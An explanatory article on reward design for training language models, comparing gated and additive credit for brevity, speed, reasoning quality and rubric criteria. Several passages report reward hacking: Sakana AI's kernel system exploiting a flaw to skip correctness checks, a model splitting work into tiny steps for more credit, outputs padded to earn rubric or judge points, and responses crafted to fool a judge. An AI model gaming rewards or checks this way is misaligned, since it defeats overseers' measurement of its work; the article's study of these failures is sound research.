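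The table shows the average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, followed by the share of answers over 4,000 tokens. Before training, accuracy was 68.0%, and 54.2% of answers were over 4,000 tokens.

| Method and length weight | Length points for any answer | Length points only if correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, 1.0 | 68.3%, 0.9% over | 68.3%, 10.7% over |
| GRPO, 0.5 | 68.7%, 0.9% over | 70.4%, 17.1% over |
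| GRPO, 0.25 | 68.8%, 2.1% over | 70.6%, 20.2% over |
| GDPO, 1.0 | 68.8%, 0.2% over | 70.4%, 4.9% over |
| GDPO, 0.5 | 68.6%, 0.5% over | 70.8%, 12.3% over |
| GDPO, 0.25 | 69.3%, 1.6% over | 71.2%, 13.8% over |

Without the condition, halving the weight barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit. The condition made the clearest difference on AIME, where 85.6% of the untrained model's answers were over the limit. All eight runs without the condition finished below the untrained model's accuracy of 55.4%, and seven of the eight runs with it finished above.

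Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that staying under 4,000 tokens is much easier for a model to learn than solving harder problems. In training runs, a smaller model earned nearly all the length points within about 100 steps, while its correctness score fell. By then it had already lost some of the long reasoning it needs for hard problems. Lowering the weight on length slows this loss only if the weight is low enough to offset the difference in difficulty, which a designer doesn't know in advance.

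The expected rewards lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p$ when it writes at length and $p_s$ when it stays under the limit. Without the condition, the short style earns more whenever

$$p_s + w > p$$

If long answers are right 20% of the time and $w$ is 0.25, the short style wins even if it never gives a right answer. With the condition, it wins only when

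$$(1 + w)\,p_s > p$$

so it would have to be right more than 16% of the time.

The condition also loosened the length limit considerably, so part of the gain may come from letting the model write more. Even at a weight of 0.25, runs without the condition had far fewer answers over the limit than most runs with it. Testing lower weights without the condition would help separate the effect of the condition itself from the effect of allowing longer answers.

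### What can go wrong among the right answers

A condition keeps wrong answers from earning brevity points, but a model can still score higher by giving up accuracy for brevity. When $w$ is 1, short answers earn more on average if they are right more than half as often as long ones. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses immediately is right 25% of the time and averages 0.50 points, because each correct guess earns 2. A model that reasons past the length limit and is right 45% of the time averages only 0.45. This may be why, under GRPO, conditioning raised average accuracy at the lower weights but not at a weight of 1.

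Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, describe two other problems with penalising only correct answers. They analyse a simple version in which a correct answer of $\ell$ tokens scores $1 - \gamma\ell$ and a wrong one scores 0. If a fraction $\rho$ of the group is correct and the correct answers have average length $\bar{L}$, the group's mean reward is $\rho(1 - \gamma\bar{L})$. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct answer is therefore

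$$A = (1 - \rho) - \gamma\,(\ell - \rho\bar{L})$$

Peng and colleagues call the first problem dilution of the length baseline. A fair rule would compare $\ell$ with $\bar{L}$, the average length of the correct answers, but the formula compares it with $\rho\bar{L}$. If two of eight answers are correct and average 5,000 tokens, the baseline is only 1,250, and both count as far too long.

Rearranging the formula shows more precisely where the harm falls:

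$$A = (1 - \rho)(1 - \gamma\bar{L}) - \gamma\,(\ell - \bar{L})$$

The second term compares a correct answer with the other correct ones, as it should. The first term is the advantage of being right, and it shrinks as the correct answers get longer. With $\gamma$ at 0.0001, it falls from 0.75 to 0.375 in the example, but it would be 0.71 if the correct answers averaged 500 tokens. The advantage is therefore smallest on the problems that take the most work to answer correctly. The penalty also needs a bound, because a correct answer longer than $1/\gamma$ tokens would score below zero, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer.

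The second problem is that a fixed penalty ignores difficulty. Hard problems often need long solutions, so a penalty strong enough to remove padding from easy answers can cut off necessary reasoning in hard ones. Peng and colleagues address both problems by computing separate advantages for correctness and length:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} - \beta\,\rho\,\big(f_i - \bar{f}_{-i}\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the length of correct answer $i$, and $\bar{f}_{-i}$ is the average of that score over the other correct answers. Wrong answers get no length term. The pass rate $\rho$ makes the length term weak on hard problems and strong on easy ones.

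On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, this averaged 68.5% accuracy with 4,908 tokens over four benchmarks. Training without a length penalty gave 68.1% with 6,061 tokens, and a linear penalty gave 64.6% with 4,747. Removing the pass rate lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.5% to 21.9%, while comparing lengths across the whole group lowered it only to 25.4%. With 30 problems and 16 answers to each, the second drop is about five answers out of 480. The evidence is therefore stronger for adjusting for difficulty than for removing the dilution.

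Some of the results don't fit their explanation. According to the analysis, dilution makes the length penalty too strong, but the version that compared lengths across the whole group produced longer answers, as if dilution had weakened the penalty. The linear penalty also lowered accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark. For a second model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.9% to 77.2% as the average answer shrank from 1,700 to 224 tokens. On AIME 2025, it fell by only 3.6 points.

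Li and colleagues saw a similar drop with Arora and Zanette's rule. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 60.5% on MATH500, compared with 87.2% without a length penalty, but its score on AIME 2024 was about the same with or without the penalty. When asked to rotate the complex number $7 + 2i$ by 90 degrees, the penalized model wrote one line of working and answered $-2i$ instead of $-2 + 7i$. Li and colleagues point to the rule's division by $s$, the standard deviation of the lengths. Answers to easy problems are often nearly the same length, so a difference of a few tokens can lower the reward as much as a difference of thousands on a hard problem.

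Even $\alpha = 0.01$ reduced the MATH500 score to 76.0%. A likely explanation is the cancellation described earlier, which also occurs when every answer in a group is right. The answers' scores then differ only because of length, and normalisation restores the pressure to shorten answers however small $\alpha$ is. Li and colleagues leave such groups out of GR3's training, which may explain part of its advantage.

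Nohara and colleagues found no such difference between the rules. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with three length-control methods, including Arora and Zanette's, at a range of strengths. With all three, accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose with average length to a peak, then levelled off or fell. Another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with a length penalty, using about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% without one, using more than 12,000. A moderate length penalty can therefore improve accuracy, so brevity isn't always just a secondary quality.

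The best length also depends on how people use the answers. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. The accuracy of the most common answer kept rising with length even after the accuracy of individual answers leveled off. A user who takes a majority vote over several answers would therefore want a weaker length penalty than one who reads a single answer.

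### Can a bounded additive term work?

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, keep an additive length term but let its direction vary from problem to problem:

$$R = y + d\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\max}}$$

$L_{\max}$ is the length limit. The value of $d$ depends on which half of the sampled answers, sorted by length, is more accurate. If the shorter half is more accurate, $d$ is −1 and length lowers the score. If the longer half is, $d$ is +1 and length raises it. If the halves are equally accurate, $d$ is 0.

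A right answer always beats a wrong one under this rule. If the right answer has length $a$ and the wrong one length $b$, the gap between their scores is

$$1 + d\,\frac{a - b}{L_{\max}}$$

The lengths of two non-empty answers always differ by less than the limit, so a right answer scores higher than a wrong one as long as the coefficient on the length term is at most 1. With a coefficient of 2 and $d$ at −1, a right answer at 90% of the limit would score −0.8, lower than the −0.2 for a wrong answer at 10%.

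The gap between the scores of a right and a wrong answer can still be very small. Suppose a group has three right answers, at 20%, 30% and 90% of the length limit, and three wrong ones, at 10%, 70% and 80%. The shorter half is more accurate, so $d$ is −1. The shortest right answer scores 0.8, but the longest scores only 0.1, and the shortest wrong answer scores −0.1. The group's mean is 0, so training barely encourages that long right answer or discourages that short wrong one.

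Scoring right answers above wrong ones also isn't enough to make training work. He et al. trained models with $y - \ell/L_{\max}$, which gives the same guarantee because it is their rule with $d$ fixed at −1. Qwen3-4B's answers first became shorter without losing accuracy. Later the average length rose again, mainly because wrong answers grew longer. He et al. suspect that the pressure to be short had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution.

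Their full rule has a safeguard that this simpler one lacks. If all the sampled answers are wrong, both halves have an accuracy of zero, so $d$ is 0 and short answers gain nothing. The same is true when all the answers are right. The rule therefore adjusts scores for length only on problems where length and accuracy are related in the sampled answers. On those problems, though, wrong answers can still earn or lose points for length.

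The gate opens too easily on hard problems. If only one of 16 sampled answers is right, that answer alone determines whether the other 15 should be longer or shorter. To check the method's stability, He and colleagues recomputed $d$ from half of the answers. When the full group had given a direction, the half gave the same one only about three quarters of the time.

Even so, the method worked well in their experiments. Qwen3-4B averaged 57.4% on four mathematics benchmarks with 6,907 tokens, compared with 54.8% and 7,767 tokens when they trained it on correctness alone. The gain was 2.6 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 1.0 for an 8-billion-parameter one. An additive length term can therefore be useful if it is bounded and is not applied when no answer is right. Comparing it with the same term applied only to correct answers would show whether gating each answer improves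 results.

### When the output is a program

When a model writes a program, a length reward depends on how much the model writes and a speed reward on how fast the program runs. For both, the scorer must decide what the program has to do before it qualifies. In Liu and colleagues' coding experiment, a program had to pass every test before its length counted, but it could receive a separate reward for running without errors even if its output was wrong.

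Adding an unconditional reward for clean execution to GDPO training reduced the share of programs with errors on all four coding benchmarks, but it also slightly lowered the average share of tests passed on each. The share with errors fell most on CodeContests, from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the pass rate there barely changed. The pass rate fell most on Taco, from 48.4% to 45.1%. Adding the reward to ordinary GRPO training raised the pass rate on three of the four benchmarks, so the reward had no consistent effect on correctness.

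KernelBench, a benchmark that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes credit for speed conditional. It asks models to write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors, to replace operations in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Its main measure counts a kernel only if it is correct and more than $p$ times as fast as the PyTorch version:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{kernel } i \text{ is correct and its speedup exceeds } p]$$

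Suppose a model writes three correct kernels with speedups of 0.8, 1.2 and 3, and a wrong one that gets a speedup of 50 by skipping most of the work. The average speedup is 13.75, almost all of it from the wrong kernel. The share of correct kernels, $\text{fast}_0$, is 0.75, while $\text{fast}_1$ is 0.5 and $\text{fast}_2$ is 0.25.

Each value is a share of tasks, so one extreme speedup can't dominate the result. But with a single threshold of $p = 2$, a correct kernel with a speedup of 1.9 scores the same as a wrong one, and a speedup of 3 scores the same as a speedup of 30. Reporting several thresholds solves this for evaluation. As a training reward, a single high threshold would give the model no credit for partial progress.

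The gate also makes passing the correctness test worth far more. If speed earned points by itself, a kernel that skipped the work would score well without passing the test. Under a gate, that kernel gets nothing if it fails and full speed credit if it passes. Because skipping work is an easy way to be fast, the kernels with the largest measured speedups are the most likely to have passed the test despite being incorrect.

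In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write and improve GPU kernels, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations. Outside users soon found that some of the results didn't hold up. The scoring rule required kernels to be correct, but Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

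A few such programs can badly distort an average. If 99% of accepted kernels have a real speedup of 1.5 and 1% have a false speedup of 100, the average rises from 1.5 to about 2.5. $\text{fast}_1$ would be wrong by at most one percentage point, but a list of the fastest kernels would consist entirely of false results. It therefore makes sense to recheck the fastest kernels first, using tests that the system couldn't access during its search.

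Sakana AI said it would strengthen its evaluation and revise its claims. Later in 2025, its researchers published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduced a benchmark that checks kernels under more varied conditions. The benchmark still gives credit for speed only when a kernel passes the correctness check, and it makes that check harder for a faulty kernel to pass.

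## Should good reasoning earn credit when the final answer is wrong?

Reasoning is harder to classify than speed or brevity, because an answer can be wrong even when most of the work behind it is sound. Suppose one answer to the purchasing manager adds up both suppliers' invoices correctly but makes a mistake in the final subtraction, while another guesses the price difference and gets it wrong. The manager can fix the first answer in a minute but can't use the second. A gate on the final figure still gives neither answer credit for reasoning.

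Wrong solutions can also contain much that is worth learning. In *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues looked for the first error in 3,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the error, and on average about a third of the steps did. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), fine-tuning a model on 50 solutions with wrong final answers activated its reasoning about as well as fine-tuning on 50 correct ones. Fifty examples probably teach a model more about how to lay out its reasoning than about mathematics, but giving the wrong solutions zero reward would have lost that benefit too.

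One argument against giving credit is that reasoning is harder to check than a final answer. A program can often check the answer, but a model usually has to assess the reasoning, and it may reward text that merely reads like mathematics. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) reports that a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps, gave 0.973 to a step that required $x$ to be both at least 5 and at most −5. If such steps earn points even when the final answer is wrong, a model trained on those scores can learn to write more of them.

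A right answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) checked 3,528 solutions to hard science and mathematics problems for shortcuts such as guessing and numerical search. Among answers that counted as correct, the share that relied on a shortcut was highest for GPT-4.1, at 44.1%, and lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 8.2%. Their detector, a panel of language models, agreed with expert labels only about 75% of the time. They call the shares lower bounds because the detector missed more shortcuts than it wrongly reported. At the same error rates, though, it would overcount shortcuts whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions used them.

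Whether a shortcut matters depends on what the answer is for. One of the problems asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. A model found them by testing numbers near the sixth root and multiplying the candidates. It skipped the number theory, but the multiplication proves the answer is right. This solution would fail a test of reasoning, but someone who just needs the factors can use it.

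### Reasoning points only for right answers

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, train models on competition-style problems that typically end by asking for a proof. A judge model, o3-mini, compares each proof with a reference solution. It returns a verdict on correctness, $c$, and a process score, $p$, which rates the reasoning from 1 to 5. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\; p/4) & \text{if } c = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

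A correct proof gets 0.7 if it has the lowest process score and 1 if it scores 4 or 5, while a wrong proof gets 0 however good its reasoning looks. Tu and colleagues defend giving wrong proofs no credit by arguing that the process score measures fluent structure, not logical validity. The question usually states the conclusion, so a model can copy it and pad the proof with invalid steps.

They compared this gate with a softer one, which lets wrong proofs keep some reward, and with a plain weighted sum. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

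| Version | Accuracy | Wrong proofs with a process score of 3 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gate | 39.13% | 34.2% |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 0% |

The test set has only 46 problems, so the hard-gated version's lead is three problems over the version with no gate and two over the soft-gated version. Three runs of the hard-gated version solved 20, 21 and 22 problems. The order of the three versions is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

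The harm more likely came from the small group size than from wrong proofs outscoring right ones. If the ungated version used the same weights, a wrong proof with a process score of 3 got 0.3, while a right one got at least 0.7. But Tu and colleagues sampled only two proofs per problem, and the better of two outputs gets the same advantage however small its lead. A wrong proof that scores 3 against another wrong proof that scores 2 is therefore reinforced as strongly as a right proof against a wrong one. On a problem that the model solves 30% of the time, both proofs are wrong 49% of the time, and the process score alone then determines what the model learns. A larger group would contain a right proof more often, so the harm might be smaller.

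*LongTraceRL* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about long documents. The model trained with rubric rewards for only correct answers averaged 59.0 across the benchmarks, compared with 57.1 for the model trained with rubric rewards for every answer. During training, the second model had lower rubric scores and fewer correct answers but a higher total reward, because its wrong answers also earned rubric points. It increasingly listed names from the documents that resembled the ones the rubric rewarded.

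### What a wrong answer can still earn

StructReward, a method for problems about images, scores reasoning without a judge model. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, keep one reference solution for each problem and compare the result of each step in the model's answer with the results in the reference, using fixed rules for numbers, formulas and short text. The reward is

$$R = 0.10\,F + 0.25\,C + 0.75\,C\,P\,(1 + 0.15\,K)$$

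Here $F$ is 1 if the answer follows the required format, $C$ is 1 if the final answer is right, $P$ is the share of the answer's steps that match the reference in order, and $K$ is 1 if the last step agrees with the final answer. The table assumes a correct format, and $K = 1$ wherever any step of a right answer matches:

| Answer | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong, with every step but the last matching | 0.10 |
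| Right, with no matching steps | 0.35 |
| Right, with one of five steps matching | 0.52 |
| Right, with four of five steps matching | 1.04 |
| Right, with every step matching | 1.2125 |

Since $C$ multiplies the whole process term, a wrong answer can earn at most the 0.10 for format.

The process term measures agreement with one solution, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so a valid proof by another route may match only at the end and score 0.52. The gate stops wrong answers from earning process points, but a lucky guess can still earn all of them. Because $P$ divides by the number of steps the model wrote, not the number in the reference, a one-step answer that states the right result can match the last reference step and earn the full 1.2125, more than a careful five-step solution with one unmatched step.

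The format term remains additive. As with brevity points, reducing its weight doesn't weaken its effect when every answer to a problem is wrong. If one of eight wrong answers is malformed, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38 each. An additive format term is easier to defend than additive points for reasoning, because the scorer can't read a malformed answer and the term stops affecting training once every answer follows the format.

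*SAIL-RL* (2025) also adds a format term with a weight of 0.1, but it multiplies the verdicts on the reasoning and the answer. A lucky guess with irrelevant reasoning therefore earns only the format points, just like a wrong answer. The drawback is that a mistake in judging the reasoning affects the score as much as a mistake in judging the answer.

StructReward raised the average score on four benchmarks by 3.6 to 4.4 points over the untrained models, depending on model size. However, the training included other components, each result comes from a single trained model, and no experiment removed the gate that withholds process points from wrong answers. The gain therefore doesn't show that the gate helped.

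### Step scores when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) almost reverses this arrangement. It samples eight answers to each problem and uses a program to check the final answers. If some are right and some wrong, training uses correctness alone and ignores the reasoning. If all eight are wrong, correctness can't separate them, so training uses step scores from a process reward model instead. If all eight are right, training doesn't use the step scores.

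When the step scores do count, each step gets credit for what follows it as well as for itself. With $r_{i,k}$ for the score of step $k$ in answer $i$, which has $S_i$ steps, the credit for step $j$ is

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Training then compares this credit with the average for all steps in the group. A good step earns more credit if it leads to further good steps.

The table averages the published results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model over six mathematics benchmarks:

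| Training signal | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Final answer only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, always on | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, always on | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, only when all answers are wrong | 27.8% |

VeriGate improved on training on the final answer alone by 3.0 percentage points with the smaller model and by 1.6 points (from 42.0% to 43.6%) with the 7-billion-parameter model. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of the relative improvements on each benchmark. For the smaller model, most of the average gain comes from one competition benchmark, AMC, where a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% counts as 83.5%. For the larger model, the biggest relative gain is on AIME, where solving one more problem out of 30 counts as 50%.

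The step scores helped when the result of the answer check determined when to use them, but hurt when they replaced that check. The always-on versions in the table don't use the final answer, so they don't test adding the two signals. A separate experiment added them on every problem, and giving correctness more weight didn't consistently improve results.

The step credit is also biased toward long answers. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of an eight-step answer gets a credit of 4, and the first step of a four-step answer gets 2. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the credits for a problem by the same amount has no effect, but splitting an answer into more steps doesn't shift them all equally.

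### Bad judge or real merit?

A high process score on a wrong answer can mean that the judge overrated fluent text or that the reasoning was mostly sound. The 34.2% in *H2R* doesn't show which. The judge's instructions cap the process score of a wrong proof at 3, so every proof in that group scored exactly 3. Some may have been nearly complete proofs with one gap, and others may have been padding. The 0% under the hard gate doesn't show which either, because the gate changes the reward and not the judge. It may only mean that wrong proofs no longer earned any reward for such scores.

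Agrawal and colleagues provide better evidence by also scoring answers with a second process reward model that was not used in training. On hard problems, the model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in its training and 0.03 from the second scorer. VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models solved under 2% of the problems, so almost all of these scores are for wrong answers. Most of the first model's apparent merit was therefore specific to one scorer. The wrong answers with high scores also tended to be longer and have more steps.

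That result describes answers written after a model has had time to learn the judge's weaknesses. Early in training, a high score for a wrong answer may more often reflect real partial merit, so the best way to score wrong answers could change during a single run.

Human relabelling could settle the question for a given judge. Two mathematicians would independently read wrong answers with high and low process scores, without seeing the scores, and mark the first error in each. They would then decide whether correcting that error leaves a valid solution. If the high-scoring answers are much easier to repair, the judge is detecting real merit that a hard gate discards; otherwise it is rewarding fluency. Tu and colleagues had two people check 25 proofs, but only for correctness. The checkers agreed with the judge on 19 of the 20 proofs chosen at random. Comparing the two mathematicians' judgements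 would also show how far experts agree about partial merit, which Ren and colleagues couldn't measure because only one expert labelled each solution.

Another test is whether a model can reach the right answer from the correct part of a wrong solution. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu and colleagues cut wrong solutions off before the first error and had the model continue from each cut 32 times. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model had failed in all 32 original attempts but succeeded from at least one of these starting points. However, 32 failed attempts can supply up to 32 starting points, and so up to 1,024 further tries, which weakens the evidence. A fair comparison would give the model as many new attempts from the beginning.

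### Credit for the part before the error

Even when the judge is right, a single score for the whole answer doesn't separate the good steps from the bad ones. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step five and earns 0.4 for its good start, training applies that score to all ten steps, including the mistake. VPPO, the method in *Save the Good Prefix*, gives a wrong answer credit only for the steps before its first error. The process reward model only has to find that error. Every step of a correct answer gets 1, while a wrong answer gets 0.5 for each step before the error and 0 from there on.

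Suppose a group has two answers of equal length, one right and one that goes wrong 40% of the way through. The right answer scores 1 throughout, while the wrong one scores 0.5 up to the mistake and 0 after it, for an average of 0.2. The group's mean is therefore 0.6. Subtracting that mean gives the right answer an advantage of 0.4, the sound part of the wrong answer −0.1, and the rest of it −0.6. If both answers went wrong 40% of the way through, the mean would be 0.2, so the sound parts would get 0.3 and the rest −0.2. In that case, the model can learn from the sound steps without learning to repeat the mistake.

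Liu and colleagues compared this with two ways of turning the same kind of information into one score per answer. The figures are average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer only | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Final answer mixed with the average step score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| One partial score for the share of steps before the error | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
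| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

Mixing in step scores was worse than ignoring the reasoning, which is consistent with the case for a gate. But VPPO beat training on the final answer alone for all three models, so partly correct reasoning can be worth crediting, apparently depending on where the credit goes.

VPPO was still prone to a form of reward hacking. When every step before the error earned credit, the model split its work into many tiny steps so that more text came before the mistake. Withholding credit from the last stretch before the error greatly reduced this. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) instead rewards each new piece of reasoning for how much more useful it makes the solution so far. Combined with a reward for the final answer, this kept training stable, whereas ordinary step scores improved the model at first and then made training collapse.

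Such gains are not easy to reproduce on other tasks. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of a wide range of process rewards helped at any of three model sizes or on either of two datasets. These included separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer, judge scores, and rule-based checks of intermediate values. A plausible reward for linear algebra also differed substantially from one for logical inference, so a designer may have to build and test step credit separately for each kind of problem.

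## What if the judge misjudges the core criterion?

Under a gate, the judge's verdict on the core criterion also decides whether the secondary points count, so one wrong verdict can change the score by more than it would under addition. Suppose correctness is worth half the score and presentation the other half. The judge gets correctness wrong 10% of the time, for right and wrong outputs alike, and never makes a mistake about presentation. With a single core criterion, conditional credit and a veto give the same scores, so one column of the table covers both. Each cell gives the average score and then the standard deviation:

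| Output | Addition | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, polished | 0.95, 0.15 | 0.90, 0.30 |
| Right, plain | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.45, 0.15 |
| Wrong, polished | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.10, 0.30 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.05, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.15 |

On average, the wrong polished output scores higher than the right plain one under addition, but much lower under the gate. The gate reduces the right polished output's average only from 0.95 to 0.90, but it doubles the standard deviation, because a wrong rejection now removes the whole score instead of half.

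How accurate the judge has to be depends on the weight of the core. Let $c$ be the core's share of the points, $a$ the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts and $b$ the share of right outputs that it rejects. A right plain output averages $c(1-b)$ under both rules. A wrong polished output averages $ca + (1-c)$ under addition and $a$ under a gate. The right plain output stays ahead when

$$c > \frac{1}{2-a-b} \;\;\text{(addition)} \qquad\qquad c > \frac{a}{1-b} \;\;\text{(gate)}$$

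With errors of 10% either way, the core needs 56% of the points under addition but only 11% under a gate.

That advantage almost disappears when the judge is bad enough. At the average error rates that Cai and colleagues found for explained wrong answers and unexplained right ones, the core must carry 94% of the points to keep the right answer first under addition, and 92% under a gate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of their judges, the figures are 63% and 36%. With that judge, a gate would keep the right answer first in a rubric with 6 core points out of 10, but addition wouldn't.

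The gate's advantage is also smaller in a single comparison than in the averages. If the core is worth 6 points out of 10 and the judge misjudges it 10% of the time, a correct but plain output beats an incorrect but polished one 81% of the time under both rules. The incorrect output wins 19% of the time under addition and 10% under a gate, where the other 9% of comparisons are ties at zero.

### Living with a noisier score

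Doubling the standard deviation matters most when a benchmark is small. If judge error were the only source of variation, a benchmark would need four times as many tasks with a gate as with additive scoring to measure the average score equally precisely for a model that always gives correct, polished answers.

Judging the core criterion three times and taking the majority verdict is cheaper. If the three verdicts err independently, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the gated score's standard deviation falls from 0.30 to about 0.165, close to the additive score's 0.15. Judges tend to repeat their mistakes, though, so asking one model three times will help less. Asking three different models would probably come closer to these figures.

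In group-relative training, the gate's extra noise sometimes makes no difference. Suppose all eight outputs in a group are correct and polished, and the judge wrongly rejects one. That output scores 0 under a gate and 0.5 under addition, while the other seven score 1. Its advantage is −2.65 under both rules, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in the size of the gap. The gate does more damage when the outputs differ in polish. If the judge wrongly rejects a correct, polished output and accepts a correct, plain one, addition scores both at 0.5, but the gate scores the polished one at 0 and pushes the model away from it.

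Errors also accumulate when an output must pass several criteria. If each gate wrongly fails 5% of good outputs, independently of the others, five gates pass 77% of good outputs and ten pass 60%. For ten gates to pass 95%, each could wrongly fail only about 0.5%. If the errors aren't independent, ten gates with a 5% error rate could pass anywhere from 50% of good outputs, when no two errors fall on the same output, to 95%, when every gate wrongly fails the same outputs.

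How much these errors lower the score depends on which points the gate controls. Suppose an output is perfect, ten equally weighted core criteria share half the points, and the judge's only errors are wrongly failing each core criterion 5% of the time, independently. The output's average score is 0.975 under addition, 0.77 under conditional credit and 0.60 under a veto. Conditional credit lowers the score less than a veto does because the output still earns points for each core criterion that the judge passes.

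A designer could also require only nine passes out of ten. This would let 91% of good outputs through, but it would also pass 63% of outputs that really fail one core criterion, even if the judge always catches that failure. That is acceptable only if no single criterion is essential, which would mean the ten criteria weren't all core.

### A veto with a trained judge

Yu and colleagues put much of their effort into making the judge reliable enough to veto an output. Their method, RLR³, trains a 30-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The method's mask sets the whole score to zero if an output fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

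The method judges criteria in two ways. If a program can check the content, a language model extracts the relevant value from the output, such as a number or a date, and a program compares it with the target. The model has no access to the target during extraction, so it can't copy the right value. For all other criteria, the same model reads the output and gives no, half or full credit. In both cases the model has no access to the image, so it can't work out the answer itself and credit the output for it.

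The untrained judge would have been a poor basis for a veto. It got 71.7% of criteria right and every criterion right for only 51.9% of responses, partly because it often chose the wrong way to check a criterion. Training on labels from stronger models raised these figures to 94.3% and 85.5%, and reinforcement learning raised them to 95.0% and 87.3%. The test responses have about three criteria each, so if errors were independent, 95.0% accuracy per criterion would leave about 85% of responses without a mistake, close to the measured 87.3%. Mistakes on additional criteria don't change the mask. The labels are the median verdicts of several frontier models, so the judge's accuracy measures agreement with those models, not with people.

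A second test used 1,000 responses written to go wrong in particular ways. The table gives the rate at which the judge wrongly gave credit:

| Type of response | Full method | Without the program check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discusses the problem but gives no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Off topic | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% |

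On ordinary responses, accuracy was 95.0% with the program check and 95.3% without it. A designer who tested the judge only on ordinary responses would therefore have seen no reason to include the check.

In one of the published examples, the question asks which book on a price list costs the least. The response copies out the prices, surrounds them with integrals, and concludes that the cheapest book corresponds to the smallest eigenvalue of the price matrix. It never names a book. The judge gave it full credit, reasoning that the lowest price in the response belonged to the right book. The extractor found no title, so the program gave it zero.

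The program check doesn't make the gate safe, however. On responses written to fool the judge, the error rate was 21.4% for criteria with a program check and 13.7% for the others. The program compares values exactly, but it depends on a language model to find them, and that model sometimes supplies a value that isn't in the response.

Misjudging the core criterion matters more under a gate because fooling the judge raises the score more. In the example where correctness is worth half the score, suppose a model learns to turn plausible wrong answers into deceptive ones, raising the judge's false acceptance rate from 5.6% to 18.0%. A wrong but polished output then gains an average of 0.062 under addition and 0.124 under a gate, so the gate doubles the incentive to find the judge's weaknesses. The output's average score is still far lower under the gate, at 0.18 instead of 0.59.

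### A gate that depends on the other outputs

RLR³ has another source of error because its mask uses rescaled scores instead of the judge's original ones. The method rescales each criterion's scores within the group of outputs being compared, to spread out scores that lie close together, such as those for transcriptions that all match the target by more than 90%. If every score is above a threshold, the rescaled scores run from 0.5 to 1. If every score is at or below it, they run from 0 to 0.5. If the group has scores on both sides, they run from 0 to 1.

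For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a task might have two essential transcription criteria on which the outputs in the group score between 0.90 and 0.99. An output that scores 0.98 on both has rescaled scores of about 0.94. Both criteria count as partly met, so the mask gives the output zero. If the best output had scored 0.98 instead of 0.99, the same transcription would have earned full marks.

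The opposite can happen when every output fails. If scores on the only essential criterion range from 0.1 to 0.3, the best output's rescaled score is 0.5, which counts as partly met and opens the gate. This gives the model something to learn from a hard task, but the output that passes the gate is only the least bad one. Neither problem affects criteria that can only score 0 or 1, because rescaling leaves those scores unchanged.

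Applying the mask to the original scores and using the rescaled scores only to calculate the reward would avoid both problems. It would also make the gate easier to audit, because whether an output passes would not depend on its group.

Training with RLR³ gave better results than training on the final answer alone. Across 15 benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 73.5. With three different training sets, training on the final answer raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, while RLR³ raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. Each of these six results is for the saved version of the model that scored best on those same benchmarks, so all six are probably a little too high.

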